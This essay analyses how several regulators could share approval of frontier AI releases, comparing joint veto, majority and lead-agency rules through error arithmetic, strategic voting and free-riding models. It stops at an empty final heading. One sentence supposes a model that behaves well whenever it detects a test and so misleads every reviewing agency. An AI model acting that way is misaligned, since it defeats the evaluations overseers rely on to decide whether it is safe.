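# Unanimous Veto, Majority Vote or Lead Agency: How Several Regulators Should Approve the Release of Powerful AI

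## The ways several regulators can share one approval

A developer usually needs official permission before it sells a product that could do serious harm, such as a new drug or a nuclear reactor, and for many of these products more than one agency has a say. Suppose three agencies examine a powerful AI model, and two approve it but the third objects. Whether the model can be released depends on the rules lawmakers have already set for how many agencies must agree and whether any agency's decision counts for more than the others'.

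Five rules cover most of what those lawmakers could have chosen. The table orders them by how easily a single regulator can stop a release, from hardest to easiest.

| Rule | What approval takes | Two approve, one objects |
|---|---|---|
| Any one regulator can approve | One yes | The model ships |
| Lead agency with consultation | A yes from the lead agency, after it has heard the others | The model ships if the lead agency is one of the two and keeps to its view |
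| Majority approval | A yes from more than half | The model ships |
| Majority with veto | A yes from more than half, and no explicit veto | The model ships unless the objector casts a veto |
| Joint veto | A yes from every regulator | The model does not ship |

Where a rule simply counts approvals, one line of arithmetic gives the number of refusals that will block a product. If approval takes *k* of *n* regulators, blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1. With three regulators that means three refusals when any one can approve, two under majority approval and one under a joint veto. Adding a regulator pushes the first and last of these in opposite directions: a fourth agency gives the applicant one more door to try under the any-one rule, and one more signature to collect under a joint veto. (How often each rule then passes a bad product or stops a good one depends on how often the agencies err, and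 on whether they err together.)

Vote counts alone don't explain the other two rules. The lead agency's place in the table assumes that the objector is an adviser. If the lead agency objects, the model stays off the market however many advisers favour it, so the choice of lead decides much of the outcome in advance. Under a joint veto, an undecided agency blocks a release as effectively as an alarmed one. Majority with veto instead gives each regulator two ways to disagree. An agency with moderate doubts can vote no, lose, and leave its doubts on the record, while an agency that finds the release intolerable has to cast a veto and take responsibility for it.

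The law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi doubt that lawmakers could avoid these problems by merging the agencies. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), they point out that disputes over jurisdiction persisted after the Department of Homeland Security absorbed more than forty agencies. A merger tends to move disagreements inside one agency, where outsiders have more trouble seeing them. In a reply to their article, Biber (2012) treats the choice between combining decisions and splitting them up as a question that never goes away.

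### Consultation, concurrence and binding conditions

Legislatures often set the balance between agencies by giving one agency duties to another. Freeman and Rossi rank the American versions of these duties by how heavily they burden the deciding agency.

Consultation is the weakest form of sharing, because the deciding agency seeks advice but remains free to reject it. Sometimes even seeking advice is optional. Under the pesticide statute, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other agencies when it considers a pesticide, but it doesn't have to. Elsewhere consultation is compulsory, and sometimes the agency must also respond publicly. Before the EPA issues regulations under the same statute, it must ask the Secretary of Agriculture and the Secretary of Health and Human Services for their opinions. If they reply in writing within thirty days, it must publish their comments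 with its response, which a court can later examine. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydropower dams, makes the final decision but has less discretion. It may depart from other agencies' recommendations only if it believes that following them would conflict with its legal duties, and it must publish findings to support that belief.

Concurrence works differently, because the first agency has no power to act without the second's consent. The Secretary of the Interior cannot issue regulations on coal mining waste until the EPA concurs. FERC needs the Secretary of Defense's concurrence before it authorizes a liquefied natural gas facility that would affect military training. In both cases the second agency can block the action but cannot take it itself. When Congress gives two agencies joint responsibility, as it did with the EPA and the Commerce Department over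 state coastal protection plans, each can block the other. This is the joint veto in the table.

Binding conditions fall between advice and consent. A second agency sets terms that the deciding agency must respect, but has no vote on the application. In the nearest American example, the EPA sets the limits on radioactive releases from nuclear waste repositories, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not license a repository on terms inconsistent with those limits. Freeman and Rossi class the EPA's power as a mild form of concurrence. They say it falls short of "a roving veto power", since it constrains the other agency only in certain domains. That seems right, although a strict enough limit would amount to a refusal. For an AI model, a biosecurity agency with this power might require the developer to block certain requests, while another agency decides whether to approve the release.

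An agency's formal role in a statute is a poor guide to whether it can stop a project. Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act only requires federal agencies to consult the wildlife agencies before major actions. But an agency that disregards the advice risks civil and criminal penalties, and a court may strike down its decision as arbitrary. The Supreme Court observed in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that the wildlife agency's opinion, advisory in theory, has "a powerful coercive effect". A lead agency with a duty to consult can therefore end up in much the same position as one of several agencies that each hold a veto. Conversely, an agency with a formal veto may have little real influence if it lacks the staff to review the application.

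Freeman and Rossi's scale runs from optional advice to mutual veto. It leaves out voting because US statutes of this kind usually pair one acting agency with others that have an interest, while majority rules need the agencies to sit as a committee. Freeman and Rossi's judgement that coordination is generally worthwhile is more tentative than their sorting of the statutes, since it rests largely on case examples, including some policies that Freeman worked on in the White House in 2009 and 2010. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, still based a recommendation on the study.

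### Deadlines, silence and escalation

In the opening example all three agencies answer, but suppose two approve and the third never replies. A default on silence determines what happens next, and it can matter as much as the voting rule. With no deadline, a silent agency under a joint veto blocks the release indefinitely. If silence past a deadline counts as consent, an agency has to act to block the release, which weakens the joint veto. If silence counts as refusal, the applicant at least gets a prompt answer that it may be able to contest. The thirty-day rule in the pesticide statute is milder. Departments that miss the deadline lose their right to a published response, and the EPA proceeds.

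Whether it is safer to treat an agency's silence as consent or as refusal depends on whether the agencies can review releases on time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed and now abbreviated CAISSI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. If such a body had to sign off on every release, its staff shortages would lead to approvals without review if silence counted as consent, and to delays if it counted as refusal.

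A lead agency can do little without deadlines, as the permitting of electric transmission lines across federal land shows. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by long waits, told the Department of Energy to coordinate the federal permits. Energy and eight other agencies signed an agreement in 2006 that put Energy in the lead, but this did not by itself let Energy hurry the others, and applicants still went through the agencies one after another. In 2009 the nine signed a new agreement that gave the lead on federal land to the Departments of the Interior and Agriculture, which manage most of it. It also set timelines and had the agencies review applications at the same time, using a single record.

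Escalation sends a deadlock to a higher official or council, so an objecting agency can force a hearing but can't block approval. Freeman and Rossi think such an arbiter is necessary where agencies refuse to work together, and they point to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body under the Treasury Secretary that Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, cautions that when Congress orders agencies to coordinate, it may blur responsibility and insulate them from the President, unless the President has a part in the process from the start. The opposite worry is that a political superior will pressure the technical staff. ABC News reported that critics raised this worry when officials at CAISI were asked to report informally to a White House office, though others thought the closer tie might bring the centre more prominence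 and money.

### Approval regulation

All of these rules presuppose that the agencies have evidence to judge, which the developer must supply under approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow it. Their model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires clinical trials and can then keep a drug off the market.

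Approval regulation needs both the power to require tests and the power to withhold permission to release. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but it did not make release depend on those results. A licence that a firm could get without any testing would be an ordinary barrier to entry. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two powers reinforce each other. A regulator can insist on particular tests because the firm needs its approval, and the firm tests more because the regulator's standard is higher than its own. A firm with more products on the way also has reason to keep the regulator's good opinion.

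*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for licensing that can cover development and production as well as marketing. One of its models, the Federal Aviation Administration, certifies an aircraft's design and its manufacture separately. A single product can therefore need several approvals, and lawmakers could set a different rule for how regulators share each one.

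Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the FDA's methods would transfer easily to AI. A drug is a fixed molecule, whereas developers and users can modify an AI model after approval, so regulators would have to decide when a modified model needs a new approval. Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong in a trial, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it will. For AI, the list of possible harms is itself uncertain. Agencies that share an approval decision could disagree about a model because one of them looked for a danger the others had not considered.

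### Four outcomes, and why safety is the hardest to measure

A sharing rule can go wrong in four ways that researchers try to measure. The first is false approval, when regulators let through a product they should have stopped. Researchers usually estimate this from the share of approved products that later cause accidents, receive new warnings or are withdrawn. These problems are counted only if someone looks for them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

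False refusals, in which regulators block a product they should have approved, are harder to detect. Researchers can look for products that one country refused and another allowed, or that an agency rejected and later accepted without much new evidence. Delay is easier to measure because most applications carry dates. But the recorded time may include delays the applicant caused, and abandoned applications never get a decision date, so the slowest cases can drop out of the average. Carpenter and Ezell add that the main cost of approval regulation lies in the tests that come before the decision, which a count of days at the agency would miss.

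Forum shopping is an applicant's choice of the regulator, route or country most likely to approve. Researchers can check whether applicants with a choice cluster where approval is easiest, but firms may also choose an agency for its speed or expertise, and application files rarely show why. Freeman and Rossi relay accounts that banks in the 2008 crisis took their case to sympathetic regulators to offset a tougher one. The any-one rule, under which one regulator's approval is enough, encourages forum shopping. A joint veto prevents it within one country, but Freeman and Rossi observe that when every agency has a veto, an interest group that captures one agency could disable the whole scheme. A rival firm could then keep a product off the market by winning over one agency.

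Of the four, the two that concern safety are much harder to measure than the others, because refused products seldom reach anyone who could show whether they were dangerous. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous. One gate approves 90 models, including 5 of the dangerous ones, and a stricter gate approves 60, including 2. An observer who can see only released models finds that 5.6% of the first group and 3.3% of the second cause harm, and correctly concludes that the stricter gate is safer. But the observer cannot see that the first gate refused 5 harmless models and the second refused 32. People who judge only by accidents will tend to favour the joint veto, while those who judge only by speed will tend to favour a single decision-maker.

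Records are even harder to interpret for AI. Carpenter and Ezell note that nobody is likely to seize a failed drug, but a thief could copy a refused model or a rival could build a similar one. A refusal that looks like a success in the records may therefore not have prevented the harm. If the harm is a rare catastrophe, a bad rule could go years without a recorded failure.

### Why the question arises for frontier AI

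Decisions about frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, involve several agencies because none has all the relevant expertise. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members of a group that tests models for national security risks. Besides the institute, since re-established as CAISI, they include the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies. None of the founding members is the obvious agency to handle loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts outside human direction. A bipartisan bill would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's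 *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Cyber risk already has a lead decision-maker of sorts in the director of the NSA. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director determines, after consulting other officials, which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to qualify for early government access. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside equipped to catch a mistake. The order rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence, although Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting system a "de facto" one. If the NSA were satisfied with a model's cyber risks but biologists at another agency were alarmed by what it could teach a novice, the order would not settle which agency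 should prevail.

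## What the arithmetic of errors and waiting predicts

When agencies assess the same danger and disagree about a release, at least one of them is wrong. The weight a lone objection deserves therefore depends on how often agencies approve dangerous releases and how often they block safe ones. Economists worked out most of this arithmetic in the 1980s while studying how companies choose investment projects.

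*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of making such choices. A hierarchy is a joint veto in which reviewers take turns. A project passes from one reviewer up to the next and goes ahead only if all of them approve it. A polyarchy uses the any-one rule, so a project rejected by one reviewer goes to the next and goes ahead as soon as anyone approves it. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees, whose members all review every project and can require any number of approvals. The reviewers in this work share the same goals and disagree only because each has imperfect evidence. Each reports only a yes or a no.

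### Three agencies, four rules

Suppose each of *n* agencies approves a given model with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least *k* of them approve is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly *j* agencies approve. For a joint veto, the sum reduces to *pⁿ*. For the any-one rule, it equals one minus the chance that all the agencies refuse.

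In this example, three agencies each approve a safe model with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.2. These numbers are invented, and the rest of the section uses them. Under majority approval, a safe model gets exactly two approvals with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243 and all three with probability 0.729, so it is approved with probability 0.972. Similar calculations for the other rules give this table.

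| Rule | Safe models approved | Dangerous models approved |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 48.8% |
| One agency alone | 90% | 20% |
| Majority approval (two of three) | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| Joint veto (all three) | 72.9% | 0.8% |

The joint veto stops nearly every dangerous model but also refuses more than a quarter of the safe ones. Majority approval makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single agency, because two agencies that get it right can outvote one that gets it wrong.

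This is a small case of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. If voters choose independently between a right and a wrong option, and each has the same probability above one half of choosing correctly, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. With five agencies instead of three, a majority would approve 99.1% of safe models and 5.8% of dangerous ones.

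Condorcet's result applies to majority votes. Under a joint veto, each added agency reduces the share of both dangerous and safe models that pass. Five agencies with a veto each would let through only 0.03% of dangerous models, but just 59% of safe ones. Requiring four approvals out of five works much better, passing 91.9% of safe models and 0.7% of dangerous ones. That beats the three-agency joint veto on both kinds of error, but it requires two more reviews for every model, and the gain depends on the two extra agencies making their mistakes independently of the rest.

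### How costly a false approval has to be

The jury theorem counts every mistake equally, which is a poor fit for dangerous products. Lawmakers choosing between majority approval and a joint veto need to know how much worse a false approval is than a false refusal.

The two rules treat a model differently only when exactly two agencies approve it. Suppose 5 of every 100 models are dangerous. Of the 95 safe ones, about 23.1 will get exactly two approvals (95 × 0.243). Of the 5 dangerous ones, about 0.48 will (5 × 0.096). A joint veto therefore turns away about 48 additional safe models for each additional dangerous one it stops. It beats majority approval only if a false approval costs more than about 48 times as much as a false refusal:

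$$\frac{0.95\times(0.972-0.729)}{0.05\times(0.104-0.008)}\approx 48$$

Sah and Stiglitz's general condition for requiring unanimity gives the same figure.

The break-even depends heavily on the share of models that are dangerous, which nobody knows for a new technology. It rises to about 250 if 1% are dangerous and falls to about 10 if 20% are. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that a committee should require more approvals the worse the projects it faces.

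By the same method, the any-one rule is best when the two mistakes do about equal harm, since 95 models in 100 are safe and it almost never refuses a safe one. Majority approval becomes best once a false approval does about 1.3 times as much harm as a false refusal, and the joint veto is best from 48 times to about 1,700 times. Beyond that, even the models that all three agencies approve do more harm than good on average, so the best policy is to refuse everything. Sah and Stiglitz exclude that case by assuming that some approval rule is worth having, an assumption that needs checking first for a product that might cause a catastrophe.

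The best rule also depends on the number of agencies. If a false approval does 100 times as much harm as a false refusal, the joint veto is best with three agencies, but with five the best rule is four approvals out of five. Sah and Stiglitz find that, away from the extremes and under a standard approximation, the best number of approvals rises as a committee grows, but by less than the number of new members. A legislature that keeps giving vetoes to additional agencies will therefore eventually make its rule too strict.

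In this arithmetic, majority with veto has an advantage only if agencies veto more readily when they have found something serious, rather than at random. If an objecting agency is twice as likely to veto when the model is dangerous, the models vetoed by one agency and approved by the other two include about 24 safe ones for each dangerous one. Blocking those models is worthwhile once a false approval does 24 times as much harm as a false refusal, which is half the ratio needed to justify blocking on any objection.

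Besides the error rates and the 5%, the figure of 48 assumes that agencies report what they find, though an agency may vote strategically once it considers what the others will do. It also assumes that an accident and a lost product can be compared on a single scale. The most important assumption is independence.

### When agencies make the same mistake

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), votes can be statistically dependent even when voters do not influence one another. Shared evidence, methods and assumptions all push votes in the same direction. For example, three agencies that deliberate separately may still read the same developer's safety report.

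Agencies that rely on the same evidence can make the same mistake, which is known as common-cause error. Suppose the three agencies judge independently half the time, as before, and the other half they all follow the same piece of evidence and reach the same verdict. In those cases they act as one agency, which approves 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones under any rule. The joint veto then approves 10.4% of dangerous models, the average of 0.8% and 20%. That is thirteen times the earlier rate and equal to the rate for majority approval when the agencies are independent. The majority rate also rises, but only from 10.4% to 15.2%.

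When the agencies share evidence half the time, the gaps between the rules halve. The joint veto now approves 81.5% of safe models against 93.6% under majority approval, a difference of about 12 points instead of 24. The difference on dangerous models shrinks from 9.6 points to 4.8. Because both differences shrink in the same proportion, the break-even stays at 48, but lawmakers gain less by choosing the right rule. Refusing everything also becomes the better policy once a false approval is about 150 times as bad as a false refusal, down from about 1,700. If a false approval were 500 times as bad, three independent agencies with vetoes would still be worth having, but refusing every model would be better than relying on three agencies that shared their evidence half the time.

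Even occasional sharing of evidence makes a joint veto much less effective. If the agencies rely on the same evidence in only one case out of 24, the veto lets through twice as many dangerous models as it would with no sharing, while the share that majority approval lets through barely changes. If they rely on the same evidence half the time, the joint veto lets through at least 10% of dangerous models, however many agencies hold a veto.

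Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, proved a related limit for majority voting. Their jurors all see one body of evidence, and each may misread it. Adding jurors cancels out the misreadings, so the majority of a large jury almost always reaches the verdict that an ideal reader of the evidence would reach. But the evidence itself can mislead. In one of their examples, the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto the scene of a crime, and even an ideal reader would convict that person. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, and it goes no higher. If test results made 10% of dangerous models look safe, a majority of a hundred competent agencies reading those results would still approve about 10% of the dangerous models. In the version published in 2004,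 Dietrich and List argue that many expert panels are in the same position as courtroom juries.

Agencies should therefore run separate tests, so that each adds new evidence instead of reinterpreting the same evidence. Even separate tests can all fail for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who run separate tests for a virus on one patient whose physiology interferes with all of them. Similarly, a model that behaved well whenever it detected a test could mislead every agency.

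The damage from shared error also depends on its form. Both the figure of one half and the idea that all three agencies fall into line at once are assumptions. In an older approach, which the encyclopedia traces to work from 1989, one voter is an opinion leader whom each of the others copies some of the time. If two of the three agencies each independently copy the leader half the time, the joint veto passes 7.2% of dangerous models instead of 10.4%. The lower figure is still nine times the rate for independent agencies.

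### When only one agency can see the danger

The opposite problem arises when agencies know different things. Suppose a model is dangerous because of its cyberattack capabilities, and only the cyber agency can detect the danger. That agency approves the model with probability 0.2, as before. The other two find nothing wrong in their own fields and approve it with probability 0.9, as they would a safe model.

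Majority approval now fails badly. The two other agencies both approve 81% of the time, which is enough to outvote the cyber agency whatever it thinks. In another 3.6% of cases one of them objects for some unrelated reason, but the cyber agency misses the danger. Altogether about 85% of these models get through. A joint veto passes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 16%. The rules treat safe models as they did before, so the break-even falls to

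$$\frac{0.95\times0.243}{0.05\times(0.846-0.162)}\approx 7$$

A joint veto is easy to justify when each agency guards against a different danger, though it looked excessive when the agencies were interchangeable. Condorcet's case for majority voting requires each voter to be right more often than not, and two of the three agencies no longer meet that condition. They are wrong about dangerous models nine times out of ten, so a majority vote on those models will usually be wrong too.

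Giving the decision to the cyber agency alone would do better still, if lawmakers knew the danger would be a cyber danger. That agency would approve 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. The other two agencies' votes carry no information about this danger, so giving them vetoes would block 19% of the models the cyber agency approves, whether safe or dangerous.

*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) shows that if an adviser is right with probability *p*, the best weight for that adviser's vote is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. When the two options are equally likely to be correct and the two errors are equally bad, an expert should decide alone if their weight exceeds the combined weight of everyone else. An expert who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94,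 while two advisers who are each right 80% of the time have a combined weight of 2.77, so the expert should decide even when both advisers disagree. If the expert is right only 90% of the time, their weight falls to 2.20, and the two advisers should prevail when they agree. Nitzan and Paroush assume that advisers err independently and that each is equally accurate whichever option is correct. That isn't true of the three agencies here, but the result supports giving a lead agency the final word only if it is much better at the question than the agencies it consults.

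The weights are of little use to a legislature that has to pick the lead agency before anyone knows what kind of danger the next model will pose. Suppose the dangerous models are divided equally among three fields, with one agency competent in each. A lead agency that decides alone will catch most of the dangers in its own field and miss nearly all the rest, so it approves about 67% of dangerous models. It is never the best of the three main options, no matter how bad a false approval is relative to a false refusal. Majority approval is better when a false approval is less than about 7 times as bad, and a joint veto is better above that. Consultation could fix this if the lead agency deferred to the right specialist on each danger, which would bring false approvals down to 20%. But the agency would have to know which adviser to believe, on a subject it doesn't understand, when the other adviser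 sees nothing wrong.

### How long each rule takes

Suppose all three agencies start their reviews at once, and the lengths of the reviews are independent and follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30 days. Under that distribution, a review still running has an average of 30 days left, however long it has already taken. The first review finishes after an average of 10 days (30 ÷ 3), the second 15 days later (30 ÷ 2), and the third 30 days after that. So the first two answers arrive after 25 days on average, and all three after 55. If each agency waits for the previous one to finish, the three reviews take 90 days on average.

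A majority decision takes slightly longer than the 25 days on average, because the first two agencies may split. They split on 18% of safe models, and the third agency then decides. Counting those cases, safe models that win majority approval wait 30 days on average, the same as they would for one agency alone. Approval under a joint veto always needs all three answers and takes 55 days on average. Refusal is much quicker because it needs only one objection. With three agencies holding vetoes, a dangerous model gets its answer in about 14 days on average.

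Sequential review saves work because a refusal spares the remaining agencies a review. By Sah and Stiglitz's formula, a safe model needs 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 reviews on average and a dangerous one 1.24. With 5% of models dangerous, the agencies would do about 12% less work than if all three reviewed everything, but each approved model would wait 35 days longer. The delay outweighs the saved work unless most applications fail. Sah and Stiglitz also rank hierarchies as the slowest arrangement and committees as the fastest, though they measure delay in steps rather than days.

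The 90-day figure follows from the averages alone, but the 55- and 25-day figures also assume that review times are independent and exponentially distributed. If every review took exactly 30 days, three agencies working in parallel would need 30 days under either rule. The two rules would also take equally long if all three agencies were waiting for the same missing document from the developer. A joint veto is slow because some reviews run much longer than others and approval has to wait for the slowest. With independent, exponentially distributed review times, the wait grows as agencies are added, reaching about 88 days for ten.

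A lead agency is fast only if it doesn't have to wait for advice. If it collects opinions from two advisers before starting its own review, the advice takes 45 days on average and the review another 30. The total of 75 days is longer than under a joint veto where the regulators review in parallel. A 30-day limit on advice would cut the total to about 55 days, but both advisers would reply in time in only 40% of cases.

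Deadlines also change the error rates. Suppose each of the three agencies holds a veto and must answer within 60 days. Each misses the deadline about 13.5% of the time. If silence counts as consent, the joint veto approves 76% of safe models and 2.9% of dangerous ones. Compared with having no deadline, that is about three more of every hundred safe models, but more than three times as many dangerous ones. If silence counts as refusal, the joint veto approves only 47% of safe models and 0.5% of dangerous ones. These figures assume that reviews of dangerous models take no longer than reviews of safe ones. If reviewers take longest over the models that worry them, treating silence as consent will let through more than 2.9% of dangerous models.

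## How agencies behave when they can block: models and laboratory tests

An official who knows the voting rule can work out when a vote will matter, and may vote differently because of it. The error rates calculated so far ignore this because they assume that each agency reports what it finds. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed how much such strategic voting could matter for juries that must be unanimous to convict. A conviction corresponds to an approval, because both need everyone's consent, and convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to a false approval.

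### Why a worried agency might approve

The three agencies in the earlier example each approve 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, and 5 models in 100 are dangerous. Suppose they all agree that a false approval is 20 times as bad as a false refusal, and one agency's tests raise an alarm. Out of 100 models, its tests would raise an alarm for 9.5 safe ones (95 × 0.1) and 4 dangerous ones (5 × 0.8). An agency deciding alone should therefore block the model, since 4 × 20 is far more than 9.5.

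Under a joint veto, an agency's objection changes the result only if the other two agencies approve. As calculated earlier, those cases include about 48 safe models for each dangerous one. If approving a dangerous model is only 20 times as bad as blocking a safe one, an official who sees an alarm but trusts the other agencies should conclude that the alarm is probably false and approve the model.

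If every agency always reasoned this way, their approvals would tell nobody anything, and the alarm would be worth heeding after all. The stable outcome lies in between. Each agency overrides just enough of its alarms, a share *a*, that it is indifferent between approving and objecting:

$$9.5\,(0.9+0.1a)^2 = 20\times4\,(0.2+0.8a)^2$$

The solution is for each agency to hide an alarm about 14% of the time. The joint veto then approves 3.1% of dangerous models instead of 0.8%, and 76.5% of safe ones instead of 72.9%. The agencies do slightly better than if they had all been honest, because an honest joint veto is too strict for these stakes. Majority approval would still roughly halve their expected loss from wrong decisions compared with the joint veto, whether or not agencies hide alarms under the veto, and it would give no agency a reason to hide one.

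In this example, agencies do best by voting honestly whenever the rule suits the relative harm of false approvals and false refusals. A joint veto suits cases where a false approval is more than 48 times as bad as a false refusal, and majority approval suits ratios between about 1.3 and 48. Breitmoser and Valasek (2017), in *A rationale for unanimity in committees*, credit the general result to Austen-Smith and Banks (1996). A legislature that chooses too strict a rule may therefore get less honest reviews as well as too many refusals.

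Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that when a jury must be unanimous to convict, adding jurors can make it more likely to convict an innocent person. Suppose half of all proposals are bad, approving a bad proposal is as harmful as rejecting a good one, and each member's evidence is right 70% of the time. If every member can veto and all vote strategically, a committee of three approves 14% of bad proposals and a committee of nine approves 20%. The share approaches 23% as the group grows. These committees also reject about half of the good proposals. According to Breitmoser and Valasek, unanimity is the only rule requiring a fixed share of votes that fails in this way as a committee becomes very large.

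Letting the agencies vote in turn doesn't help. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* cites a proof by Dekel and Piccione (2000) that the same predictions hold for sequential votes. An agency that votes last, after seeing two approvals, is in the position that the others had to imagine when they voted.

### What talking first can fix

Agencies could avoid the problem by comparing findings before they vote. Suppose the three agree to block a model when at least two of them have an alarm, which is the right policy when a false approval is 20 times as bad as a false block. They report their results, then all vote for the outcome the policy requires. The joint veto now has the same error rates as majority approval. *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) proves more generally that discussion makes a wide range of voting rules equivalent in the outcomes they can support. This is partly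 because, under majority rule, no single vote can change a result that the whole group has agreed to support. Under a joint veto, one agency can still block a release that the group agreed to approve.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 1997) responds to Feddersen and Pesendorfer by adding communication and mistrials to their model. Under certain conditions, jurors then vote honestly and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. The regulatory equivalent of a mistrial is an objection that sends the developer back for more tests instead of ending the application. In the running example, an objection that decides the outcome holds up 48 safe models for each dangerous one it catches. If a delay is a tenth as bad as losing the product, objecting becomes worthwhile once a false approval is roughly five times as bad as a false refusal, and an agency with a temporary veto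 can then vote honestly.

Talk is less reliable when the agencies weigh the errors differently. Suppose a cyber agency thinks a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, while its two partners still think it is 20 times as bad. If just one partner has an alarm, the partners will want to approve and the cyber agency will want to block. Under majority approval, the cyber agency could get the release blocked by falsely claiming an alarm of its own. The partners may come to expect this and discount its warnings, including the true ones. With a veto, it could refuse openly, so a joint veto might produce franker discussion in this case, but also more refusals.

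Researchers disagree about whether vetoes generally encourage discussion. Feddersen, quoted in Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), says unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". Breitmoser and Valasek cite Chan and colleagues (2017), who argue that unanimity lets the most patient members decide when a discussion ends, which can bring out more information.

### Leaving the work to others

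The analysis so far assumes that agencies get their evidence for free. Real reviews take staff and money, and an agency may skimp if it expects the others to catch the problem. If 5 of 100 AI models are dangerous and each agency stops 80% of the dangerous ones that remain, the first agency stops 4. A second agency with a veto stops another 0.8 on average, and a third stops 0.16, or one dangerous model for every 625 it reviews.

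Suppose a thorough review costs an agency one-hundredth as much as the harm it would suffer from a dangerous release. An agency working alone would pay for the review. When others also hold vetoes, the review is worth its cost only if those others would miss a dangerous model at least a quarter of the time (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.01). If the agencies can't see whether their partners have done the work, each will review just often enough to keep that chance at one quarter, and wave the rest through. With *n* agencies, the share of dangerous models that gets past all of them is

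$$0.25^{\,n/(n-1)}$$

Two agencies let through 6.3% of dangerous systems and three let through 12.5%, while three diligent agencies would let through 0.8%. Eight or more agencies do worse than a single agency, which lets through 20%. Adding a regulator can therefore make releases more dangerous, even when all the regulators share the same goal and make mistakes independently. The exact figures depend on an invented cost of review, and the calculation ignores the harm of false refusals.

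Lawmakers can restore the incentive by giving each agency a danger that no other agency covers, so it can't rely on a partner. A joint veto also did better in the arithmetic when agencies covered separate dangers. Advisers to a lead agency have a different reason to skimp, since their work may have no effect. With the same costs, an adviser would not find the review worthwhile if the lead agency heeded only one in five of its warnings.

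Fear of blame can also lead to free-riding under majority approval. Breitmoser and Valasek study committees whose members share a goal but also gain or lose from how they personally vote. For example, an expert may fear blame for approving a harmful drug. Under majority approval, each member would like the group to approve a good product while personally voting no, so members have a reason to exaggerate how good their evidence is to get others to vote yes. When approval must be unanimous, no member can leave the yes votes to others, so honest discussion followed by the right vote becomes a stable outcome.

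This argument supports a joint veto only when officials are personally tempted to refuse. If they instead fear being blamed for holding back an industry, each will want a dangerous model stopped but would prefer another agency to stop it. Under a joint veto one objection is enough, so each agency can wait for another to object.

### Vetoes in the hands of agencies with one mission

An agency responsible for a single danger may be blamed for an accident but lose nothing when a useful product stays off the market. In the running example, models that all three agencies find safe still include one dangerous model for about every 1,700 safe ones. An agency that thought a false approval 2,000 times as bad as a false refusal would therefore object to everything. Under a joint veto, no model would be released. Under majority approval, the other two agencies would both have to agree, and 81% of safe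 models and 4% of dangerous ones would still be released. Specialized knowledge is the best reason to give an agency a veto, but the most specialized agencies may also have missions that lead them to undervalue the benefits lost when a model is refused.

Even moderate agencies can overuse a veto when they use it to extract conditions, such as extra tests or monitoring. Suppose the burden developers will accept before giving up is spread evenly from 0 to 100 units. A single agency that wants to extract as much as possible in total would demand 50 units, and half of the developers would go ahead. If two agencies can each block the release and set their demands separately, each will demand about 33 units, and only a third of developers will go ahead. With three agencies, the demands add up to 75 units, and a quarter go ahead.

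Three agencies together would also obtain less safety work than one agency would, 1,875 units from every 100 developers instead of 2,500. Each agency ignores that its own demand drives away developers who would have given something to the others. Economists call this the tragedy of the anticommons, in which too many people can exclude others from a resource and it goes to waste. The loss disappears if the agencies agree on one joint list of conditions, and it shrinks if a single test can satisfy several agencies. A lead agency that collects the others' requests and settles the total could also eliminate the loss, without anyone holding a veto.

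### Which gate a developer would choose

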